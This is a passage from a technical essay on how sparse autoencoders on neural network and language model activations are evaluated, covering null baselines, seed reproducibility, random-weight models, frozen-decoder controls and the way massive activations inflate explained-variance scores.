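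Each of these networks takes two inputs, a position and a time, so all of its activations lie on a two-dimensional surface, which latents could tile with small regions. Patil and colleagues use a null for a different purpose, to test whether each latent correlates with physical quantities such as the steepness of the solution. They permute each quantity over the grid of positions and times 500 times, and the real correlations were more than ten standard deviations above the permuted ones. But permuting a quantity also destroys its smoothness, and two smooth patterns on the same grid often correlate strongly even when unrelated. Latents that merely tile the surface could therefore probably pass this test.

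Their held-out set illustrates the first step of the procedure. It is a random fifth of the points on a grid of 200 positions and 100 times, so almost every held-out point has training points right next to it. Holding out whole regions of the grid would test the SAE harder.

### Matching directions across seeds is cheap too

When scores are in doubt, a natural check is to retrain the SAE with another seed and see which directions recur. Delisle and Tan match each direction to the most similar one in the other SAE and call the feature shared if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. In a vision model with 6,144 latents, 29% of the features were shared by this rule, and the median cosine similarity to the closest match was 0.40.

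In a plane, two SAEs with four evenly spaced directions each would share all their features under the same rule, even on isotropic noise. No direction is more than π/m from the nearest of m evenly spaced ones, so the best cosine is at least cos(π/m), which is 0.71 for four directions, 0.81 for five and 0.995 for 32. With five directions, any true feature would also pass the stricter threshold of 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues used to count a known feature as recovered.

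In eight dimensions, two dictionaries can share many directions by chance. A random direction has a 1.8% chance of a cosine above 0.7 with a given direction, so if both dictionaries are random, about 44% of directions have a match among 32 candidates, and 99% have one among 256. A steep spectrum makes accidental matches even more likely, because training pulls the directions of both SAEs towards the same few components. In hundreds of dimensions, random directions almost never match above 0.7, so a 29% match rate would mean much more there.

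Li compares the latents' effects as well as their directions. After pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one, Li removes a latent's contribution from the layer, separately removes its partner's, and compares the two changes in the network's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. In the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the cosines between their directions and between their encoder rows were both above 0.7.

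A cheaper version stops at the layer itself, where the relative error between two contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' values across all inputs, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those values. On isotropic noise in a plane, two fine tilings that differ by half a step have c and r close to 1. But each latent shares only half of its slice with its partner, so ρ is about 0.5 and the error is about 1, four times the limit, a mismatch we would miss if we compared only the directions.

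Even this test needs a null model, because if the two tilings differ by a random rotation, they fall within an eighth of a step of each other a quarter of the time, and then every pair passes. Li's Gaussian control pairs latents from the real data with latents from an SAE trained on Gaussian data, and at most one pair in 2,560 passed in any setting. For a small layer, it would also be useful to pair two SAEs both trained on the null data, because their agreement measures how often directions recur when there is nothing to find.

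### The cost of naming the active latents

The description length of Ayonrinde and colleagues allows log₂ m bits to name each active latent, on top of the bits for its value. The order of the latents doesn't matter, though, so the exact cost of naming k of them is

log₂ (m choose k)

Identifying one latent out of 32 takes 5 bits. Identifying four takes 15.1 bits, or 20 if we name them in order.

In the eight-unit layer, with 7 bits per value, an SAE with 32 latents and an L0 of 1 uses 12 bits per activation and explains about 84.7% of the variance. The first two principal components take 14 bits at the same precision and explain 85%. At an L0 of 4, the SAE uses 43 bits, while six principal components take 42 bits and explain 99%, so a four-latent code has to explain more than 99% to improve on PCA. This PCA baseline needs no training and would catch most of the misleadingly good SAE results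 in a small layer.

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed the measure because minimizing L0 alone favors wider dictionaries. They trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The widest SAE had the lowest L0 and learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. Narrow SAEs had a high L0 and learned small fragments close to single points. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

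They also analyse a toy case in which two features, A and B, sometimes occur together. An SAE can use one latent for each, or add a third for the combination. The third latent always lowers L0. If A and B each occur on 10% of inputs independently, L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but by their formula the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. The extra latent shortens the description only when A and B are strongly correlated. The corner latents of the square and the "fir" latent of the tree example are such combinations.

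The measure is weak in the extreme case it was meant to rule out. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary for GPT-2 with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that L0 is always 1, and give its description length as 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, with 1,999 to identify the latent and 7 for its value. The printed figure appears to be the product of these two numbers instead of their sum.

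The corrected description length is still above the 1,405 bits of an ordinary SAE, but well below the 5,376 bits needed to send the activation directly. The main reason to reject this dictionary is its size, which the formula omits because the dictionary is sent only once. That omission is harmless for 32 directions in eight dimensions, where the whole dictionary is 256 numbers.

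## Language models with random weights and dictionaries with random directions

No practical dictionary can tile a space of thousands of dimensions, so an SAE on a large language model cannot reconstruct noise the way one on a two-unit layer can. It can still score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues showed this by randomising the model, and Korznikov and colleagues by randomising parts of the SAE. (As before, numbers without a named source are calculations.)

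### Five versions of one model

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models. They are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called its embedding, and each layer then adds to that vector. The SAEs used TopK with k = 32 and had 64 latents per activation dimension, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Each SAE trained on 100 million tokens, using activations from one layer of one of five versions of the model.

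| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back | The learned embeddings and the typical size of the other weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | All weights | The typical size of the weights, and a fixed vector for each token |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | A fixed vector for each token |
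| Noise control | The input, with a fresh Gaussian vector at every position | The trained weights, but no link between a token and its vector |

All the SAEs have the same L0, so their explained variance is comparable. The three random models were broadly closer to the trained model than to the noise control, which often scored far lower. Step 0 differed most from the trained model, especially in the L1 norm of the latents. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because step 0 lacks the change in weight size that training produces, which their own randomisation preserves.

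The noise control's low scores are consistent with the information-theoretic bound for Gaussian noise. Before the first layer, the control's activations are isotropic noise in 512 to 4,096 dimensions. With 32 active latents, a dictionary of this size can explain at most 73% of such noise in the smallest model and 18% in the largest.

To measure interpretability, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a short explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. The same model then judged, from the explanation alone, whether the latent was active on marked tokens in new passages. The scores for trained and random models were similar, and both were well above those of the noise control.

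These results held when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents and k on one model, and when they used ten times as much training data on two others. They also trained an SAE on the billion-parameter Pythia with only two latents per dimension and k = 4. Its explained variance was clearly worse, but its latents were about as interpretable as before, which suggests that few changes affect the interpretability score.

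### One latent per token

The random models have an easy sparse code that does not depend on tiling. Before the first layer, every activation in Pythia is one of about 50,000 token embeddings, so a dictionary with one direction per token reconstructs all of them perfectly with an L0 of 1. This works whether the embeddings are learned or random, as long as each token always has the same one. The SAEs for the 410-million-parameter model and larger models have more latents than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

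Later layers add to the embedding instead of replacing it, so the current token can remain easy to recognise deep inside a random network. The noise control is the only version without consistent token vectors, so its low scores show that this consistency matters, but they don't measure the effect of training the network.

Heap and colleagues measured how far latents depend on single tokens. For each latent, they added up its activity on each token across its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is zero if the latent fires on only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more. Entropy was generally lower in the random models than in the trained one. It rose from layer to layer only in the trained model, as one would expect if that model's later layers represent more abstract properties.

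They list nine latents from the three random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each fires on a single token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "small", in its strongest examples. One latent from layer 20 of a fully re-randomised model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", though the automatic explanation wrongly described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority. By contrast, a latent from layer 8 of the trained model fires on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

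In the trained model, some latents had both high entropy and a good interpretability score. Heap and colleagues conclude that only transformers trained on language produce such complex semantic features. They stress that SAEs on trained models may still find learned computation, but that an average interpretability score is not enough to show it. An earlier version of the paper was harsher, suggesting that SAEs provide limited insight into the structure a model has learned.

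### Why a random network keeps its input sparse

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the sparse structure in random networks: the network may preserve structure already in its input, or it may create some of its own. The first follows from simple algebra if the layer is a matrix W. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of feature directions plus a little noise:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by W gives

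Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying an input Dz by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse coefficients z but new directions, the columns of WD. A random matrix therefore preserves a sparse code without any training. Real layers are not just matrices, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the points still lay along visible arms after passing through a random network with a ReLU.

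To test the second explanation, Heap and colleagues passed the toy data and Gaussian control described in the previous section through a random two-layer network, and trained SAEs on both outputs. The large difference in sparsity between the toy data and the control almost disappeared in the network's outputs. Word vectors and their own Gaussian control both became easier to code after passing through the network. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that random networks may make their inputs sparser, but leave open which explanation accounts for the transformer results.

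The output of a random network could also be easier to code because its variance is less evenly spread. A random matrix with the first layer's proportions, 1,024 by 256, stretches some directions about three times as much as others, and the second layer adds to the imbalance. An SAE can exploit this imbalance even if the output has no sparse features. The right comparison would be Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the output, but the control in this experiment was Gaussian only at the input.

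### Replies to the random-network result

Researchers discussed the paper soon after it appeared, in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The salmon alludes to a study that questioned much of brain-imaging research. One commenter attributed the similar interpretability scores to single-token latents, since "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to get right. The entropy measurements support this. Another blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that SAE features from random networks are much worse.

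The thread also cited a similar control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features, along with others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code. They could not make much sense of the second kind and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. Human readers had noticed a difference that the automated scores later did not show.

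### Synthetic features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues began with the synthetic data described in the first section, in which about 20 of 3,200 known features are active at a time in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, every design except TopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features.

They write that 67% would normally count as reasonably strong reconstruction, but a null model scores almost as high. It uses a dictionary of only 200 directions, two for each coordinate axis, and keeps the 20 largest coordinates of each activation. Averaged over rotations of the axes, this explains about 65% of the variance of any centred data in 100 dimensions, including noise. Three trained SAEs with 3,200 latents did only slightly better. In principle, the information-theoretic bound allows a dictionary with 3,200 latents to explain up to 97% of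 the variance of Gaussian noise. A hundred dimensions are too many to tile with single directions, but with 20 active latents, L0 is a fifth of the dimension, and at that ratio middling scores are easy to reach.

The recovery figures also change when features are weighted by frequency. In the version of the data where features differ in frequency, the most common are active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. If so, the 7 to 9% of features recovered by the three weaker designs account for between half and three fifths of all feature occurrences, and the 43% recovered by TopK account for nearly 99%. An SAE that misses rare features can therefore still describe most of the data, but it is little help in finding a rare but dangerous behaviour.

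Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes it as having 16,384 features, 10,880 of them in trees where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction.

| Design, with k = 20 | Explained variance | Recovery |
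|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Korznikov and colleagues read these results as further evidence that good reconstruction can accompany poor recovery. The last three rows do show this, but ranking the designs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by recovery. Explained variance can therefore be informative for comparing SAEs of equal size and sparsity, even when the absolute score is not.

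### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Language models have no known list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. Most of these experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions and 500 million tokens of training text. They tried three restrictions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when each latent should be active and how strongly.
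- A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, while the thresholds and the decoder's directions learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

At an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 0.85 of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 0.79, the frozen encoder 0.60 and the frozen decoder 0.58. The table gives the corresponding results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds, with three further measures.

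| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, from the one or five most relevant latents. Guessing scores 0.5. The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", for example, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Its score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone.

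Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single restricted SAE does about as well as the trained one on all three. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. With five latents, the trained SAE has a wider lead on probing, 0.85 against at most 0.80.

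Some of the close results are less surprising than they look because interpretability and probing depend on when latents are active. The encoder determines this, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn much of what these measures test. Freezing the encoder is the stricter null, and only about 30% of the BatchTopK latents in that SAE had an interpretability score above 0.7. It still did better than chance at probing, which Korznikov and colleagues explain by noting that some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by accident.

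The editing score has a similar problem. An edit that changes nothing fails completely on the first part of the score and succeeds on the second, so it scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained SAEs on the same layer scored 0.53. This small gap is not evidence that random directions edit a model nearly as well as learned ones. Layer 12 of Gemma is a much better test because the trained SAE reached 0.72 there, and the frozen decoder did poorly on it.

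### How random a soft-frozen direction is

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline, but its directions are far from random. Each can be written as

u = 0.8 u₀ + 0.6 v

at the limit of what the constraint allows, where u₀ is the random starting direction and v is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Training chooses v freely. The learned part can thus have a length of up to 0.6 and make up 36% of the direction's squared length.

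In 2,304 dimensions, this allows a lot of freedom. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, and the best of 73,728 random directions reaches only about 0.09. A soft-frozen direction can reach 0.6 with any feature by turning towards it. Several latents can do better by learning the same v, because their unrelated random parts partly cancel when added. The sum of four such directions has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with v, but it uses four active latents instead of one.

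Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation shows that no latent can match an arbitrary feature exactly, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which is enough for a direction to carry information about the feature.

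They also varied the constraint. The table combines these results for BatchTopK with those for a decoder frozen at uniformly random directions.

| Lowest cosine with the start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| No constraint | No limit | 0.852 | 0.720 |

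Explained variance rises by 26 percentage points once a direction can learn a part of length 0.31, which closes more than 60% of the gap between the fully frozen and fully trained SAEs. Editing improves by 12 points in the same step. Small learned changes to the directions therefore matter a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such an SAE can score well even though none of its directions closely matches a feature, but it does much better than an SAE whose directions stay random.

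Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft constraint because of what they noticed while training a JumpReLU SAE: explained variance reached 0.80 after only 5% of the training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions were still close to their starting points. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions from different seeds are barely more similar than those of random dictionaries, with a difference of at most 1.5%. If reconstruction settles before the directions do, a levelling reconstruction curve is poor evidence that the dictionary has finished learning.

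### Which differences the measures can detect

No detailed published reply to the frozen baselines seems to exist, but Chanin's audit of SAEBench helps in judging them. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, also from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold is 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.004 for the editing score.

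The difference of 0.03 in probing is below its threshold, so a single pair of runs could not reliably detect it. The difference of 0.03 in interpretability is above its threshold and is probably real, though small. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because Korznikov and colleagues averaged some results over three seeds and used their own settings for interpretability. Retraining the SAE also adds variation. Their editing scores on layer 12 had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, which is large compared with a difference of 0.01.

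Chanin also saved several SAEs at many points during training and checked how well each measure distinguished them. Reconstruction error did so most clearly and steadily. Explained variance also showed the clearest difference in the frozen experiments. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that trained and frozen SAEs are equally good.

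Korznikov and colleagues used a probing test with five datasets. A newer, more precise test, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and a threshold of 0.004 for a single latent. Chanin found it the most reliable of the measures he audited, although it still did not separate variants of the same design well. Running the frozen baselines on sae-probes would better show how much probing accuracy depends on learning.

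In their original abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised paper, they call the findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The experiments support the revised conclusion better. They now recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and compare the SAE with the baselines on each measure separately.

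### Random directions that follow the data

Even the fully frozen decoder sometimes depended on the data. For their main results, Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of the real activations, so more of them pointed along directions of high variance. The JumpReLU version explained 0.58 of the variance with these directions, but only 0.46 with directions drawn uniformly from the sphere.

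The coordinate axes again provide a baseline for the lower figure. In 2,304 dimensions, a dictionary with two latents per axis and 160 active latents explains about 35% of the variance of any centred data, averaged over rotations. Uniformly random directions with a trained encoder add about 11 percentage points. Matching the directions' covariance to that of the activations adds another 12 points without training the directions, because the variance of Gemma's activations is spread unevenly across dimensions.

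## Large activation spaces in which a few directions hold most of the variance

Some language models have far more uneven variance than Gemma. In a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, activations have 3,584 dimensions, but a single direction holds 99.9% of their variance. Two latents, one pointing each way along that direction, would explain 99.9% of the variance with an L0 of 1 and reproduce nothing else in the layer. (As before, numbers without a named source are calculations.)

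### Effective dimension

A common measure of how many dimensions the variance really occupies is the participation ratio. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of variance of the d principal components, then

participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_d²)

When n components share the variance equally and the others have none, the ratio is n, so a flat spectrum in 768 dimensions has a ratio of 768. In the eight-unit layer from the earlier section, the first two components hold 60% and 25% of the variance. The squares of all eight shares add up to 0.431, which gives a ratio of 2.3. If the first of 768 components holds 96.85% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the ratio is 1.07.

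Because of the squares, small components barely affect the ratio. In the last example, removing the first component would raise it from 1.07 to 767. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the ratio with an entropy-based measure, which is never lower and gives small components more weight, but even that measure is only 1.4 in this example. A low effective dimension means that a few directions account for most of the variance, though the other directions can still contain some.

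The variances should be measured around the mean, as they are in explained variance. Otherwise, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes, the direction of the mean dominates the spectrum. Some papers apply the formula to individual units instead of principal components. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) does so to find layers where one unit holds nearly all the energy. Rotating the axes changes the result for individual units but not the explained variance, so principal components are better for judging an SAE.

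### Massive activations

In a language model, such a steep spectrum usually comes from a few enormous values in the activation vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these values massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single coordinate of the vector. It loosely defines them as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values were massive, and they appeared always in the same two units and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

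These values hardly depend on the text and act as constants. When Sun and colleagues replaced the values with their averages, LLaMA2-7B predicted text as well as before, but setting them to zero made its predictions collapse. Later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens where these values occur.

A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose one token in 100 lies 100 units from the origin along a fixed direction, and the others have a typical length of 1. The variance along the fixed direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, and the remaining variance is about 1, so the first principal component holds 99% of the total. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for activations measured from the origin. When they removed the part of LLaMA3 8B's first layer that writes the large values onto the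 first token, the variance no longer collapsed onto one direction.

Training concentrates the variance of a model's activations in a few directions. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held 92% of the variance in layer 6 of Pythia-160M, compared with about 4% in untrained copies. Comparing explained variance between trained and untrained versions of a model can therefore mislead, because most of the trained version's variance may lie along one direction that is easy to reconstruct.

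It may be possible to train models without massive activations. When Sun and colleagues added explicit constants to the attention layers, the large values did not develop. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a different change, a protected channel for the model's answer, and the large values reappeared inside that channel in models with 160 and 290 million parameters.

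### A score of 99.96% with a third of the rest missing

To measure how this affects SAE scores, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten language models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They used activations from a middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of up to 128 tokens. The SAEs used TopK with k = 64 and had m = 4d latents, or 3,072 for GPT-2 and 14,336 for Qwen.

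Squared error splits exactly between the first component and everything perpendicular to it. If w is the first component's share of the variance,

unexplained fraction = w × (unexplained fraction of the first component) + (1 − w) × (unexplained fraction of the rest)

The SAEs reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero. For Qwen, w is 99.888%, which leaves 0.112% of the variance for the other components. The SAE failed to explain 33.0% of that remainder, or 0.037% of the total variance, so the overall explained variance is 99.96%. The overall score understates the error outside the first component by a factor of about 890.

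| Model | Variance on the first component | Explained variance | Explained variance of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78% |

Qwen has the highest explained variance in the table, but the lowest when the first component is excluded. Two latents along that component would explain 99.89% of the variance, so the other 14,334 add about 0.07 percentage points.

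The overall score also depends on the length of the passages used in the evaluation. In longer passages, first tokens make up a smaller fraction of the text, which lowers the first component's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of three lengths. It explained 97.6% of the variance at 128 tokens, 93.7% at 512 and 88.1% at 2,049. At all three lengths, it explained between 81% and 82% of the variance outside the first component.

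### Important latents that do not recur

Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set one latent to zero. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the top latents by this measure were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run with a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. The threshold for a match is again a cosine similarity of 0.7, which two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never reach.

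The explanation is that TopK has many equally good ways to code a single line. Let v be the direction of the first component and u any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can use v itself, or it can use the pair

cos θ · v + sin θ · u  and  cos θ · v − sin θ · u

in equal amounts, so that the perpendicular parts cancel. Both codes are exact, and TopK charges nothing for large values. Another run can choose a different u and end up with directions that hardly resemble the first pair.

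Such a pair also looks very important when its latents are removed one at a time. If cos² θ is 0.03, coding a point at distance a along v takes 2.9a of each direction. Removing both latents gives a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves the other's perpendicular part uncancelled and gives about 8.3a². Real SAEs spread this coding over more latents, between 38 and 106 in each model. When Delisle and Tan removed only the perpendicular parts of GPT-2's top 50 latents, one latent at a time, the summed damage was 97.5% of the damage from removing them whole.

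An L1 penalty should prevent this, because the pair in the example needs values that add up to 5.8a, while a latent along v needs only a. Adding a small penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty reached 95 to 100% on all eight models tested. However, the penalty doesn't correct the explained variance. The GPT-2 SAE with the added penalty still missed 13.9% of the variance outside the first component, although its overall error was 0.5%.

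The ranking result depends partly on how one measures importance. If the test replaces a latent's active values with other values it often takes, rather than with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents have a match. In Pythia-1.4B the same change raises the figure to only 27.5%, so setting latents to zero doesn't fully explain the result.

### Removing the first component before training

The correction that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, has three steps:

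1. Compute the mean and the first principal component of the training activations.
2. Subtract the mean and the first component from every activation, and train the SAE on what remains.
3. Add both back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

The last step is essential because the model's predictions depend on the component. In Qwen, replacing the component with its mean raised the prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

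| Model | Top 50 matched, standard | Top 50 matched, bypass | Reduction in error outside the first component | Reduction in damage to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 92% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

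Damage here is the increase in prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. Bypass makes the top latents far more reproducible in every affected model, but it greatly improves reconstruction only in Qwen. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions that overlap with the first component. Bypass frees those latents for other uses. It also stores one extra number per token. When k was reduced to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of the gain in reconstruction and three other models kept 68 to 80%.

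Bypass made little difference to the reproducibility of the dictionary as a whole. Between 44% and 68% of all latents had a match afterward, about the same as before in most models. The problem was concentrated in roughly 1% of the latents, the ones a researcher would look at first. An existing SAE can be fixed without retraining by leaving out of the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with the first component is 0.01 or more. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then have a match.

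### Where the problem is mild or absent

The two Gemma models have reproducible top latents without correction, but their explained variance is still inflated, since the first component holds 69 to 78% of the variance and the overall score understates the remaining error by a factor of three to five. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents have a match.

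In some models, the variance is concentrated almost entirely because of the first token of each passage. Leaving it out lowers the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen the share stays at 99.7%, and in Pythia-160M it falls only from 92% to 88%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) appears to conflict with the 97% figure for Llama-3.1-8B, because it groups Llama-3-8B with the models that need hundreds of components to explain most of the variance. The two results would agree if its measurements excluded the first token.

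Many published SAEs avoid the worst of the effect through preprocessing. In the GPT-2 SAEs released by OpenAI, which rescale each activation to the same length, the error outside the first component is 1.03 times the overall error. On the original activations, the ratio is 10.9. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for a newer Qwen model, the median ratio is about 99 on all tokens. Removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations lowers it to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers.

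Image models can have the same kind of spectrum. Delisle and Tan found that one component holds 96% of the variance in DINOv2. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 1,000 working latents can adequately reconstruct an image generator's activations, and suggests that a small subspace holds most of the variance.

### How this differs from tiling

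When Delisle and Tan say that latents "tile" the first component, they mean that several latents add up to one line, not that directions spread over a whole space. A reconstruction that tiles a plane has little error along either axis, so its high score at least describes it correctly. Qwen's score is a poor description of the reconstruction because it leaves out most of the error in 3,583 of the 3,584 dimensions.

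Dictionary width also affects the two cases differently. In a plane with one active latent, doubling the dictionary cuts the error by about three quarters, whereas doubling the GPT-2 dictionary cut the error outside the first component by only about an eighth. A small layer with a steep spectrum can combine both effects. In the eight-unit layer, for example, 32 latents tile the leading plane and leave out the other six components.

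### Scoring the components separately

An SAE evaluation should report explained variance separately for the dominant components and the rest, along with the share of variance each group holds. The formula above works for any number of dominant components. In the eight-unit layer, where two components hold 85% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs both perfectly and explains 97% of the variance overall misses a fifth of the remaining variance. For language models, separating out only the first component may be enough. In Pythia-160M, removing it raised the share of matched top latents from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 49 more components brought no consistent improvement. The evaluation should also state the passage length and whether first tokens are included.

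Researchers who compare two SAEs only by overall explained variance can choose the worse one. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on Qwen activations after whitening, which rescales the principal components to make their variances more equal. It explained 99.90% of the overall variance, slightly less than the standard SAE's 99.96%. But it explained 80% of the variance outside the first component, compared with 68% for the standard SAE, and did less damage to the model's predictions.

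The score on the variance outside the first principal component still needs a baseline. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with a code that keeps the 64 largest principal-component coordinates of each activation, not counting the first component. On GPT-2, this code explained 64% of the remaining variance and the SAE explained 86%. On Qwen, the figures were 53% and 68%. The SAEs therefore find something outside the first component that suits a sparse code. A Gaussian null with the same covariance, scored after removing the first component, would be a stricter test. Such a null would be useless for Qwen if scored on total variance, because the score on real activations could exceed the score on the null by at most 0.11 points.
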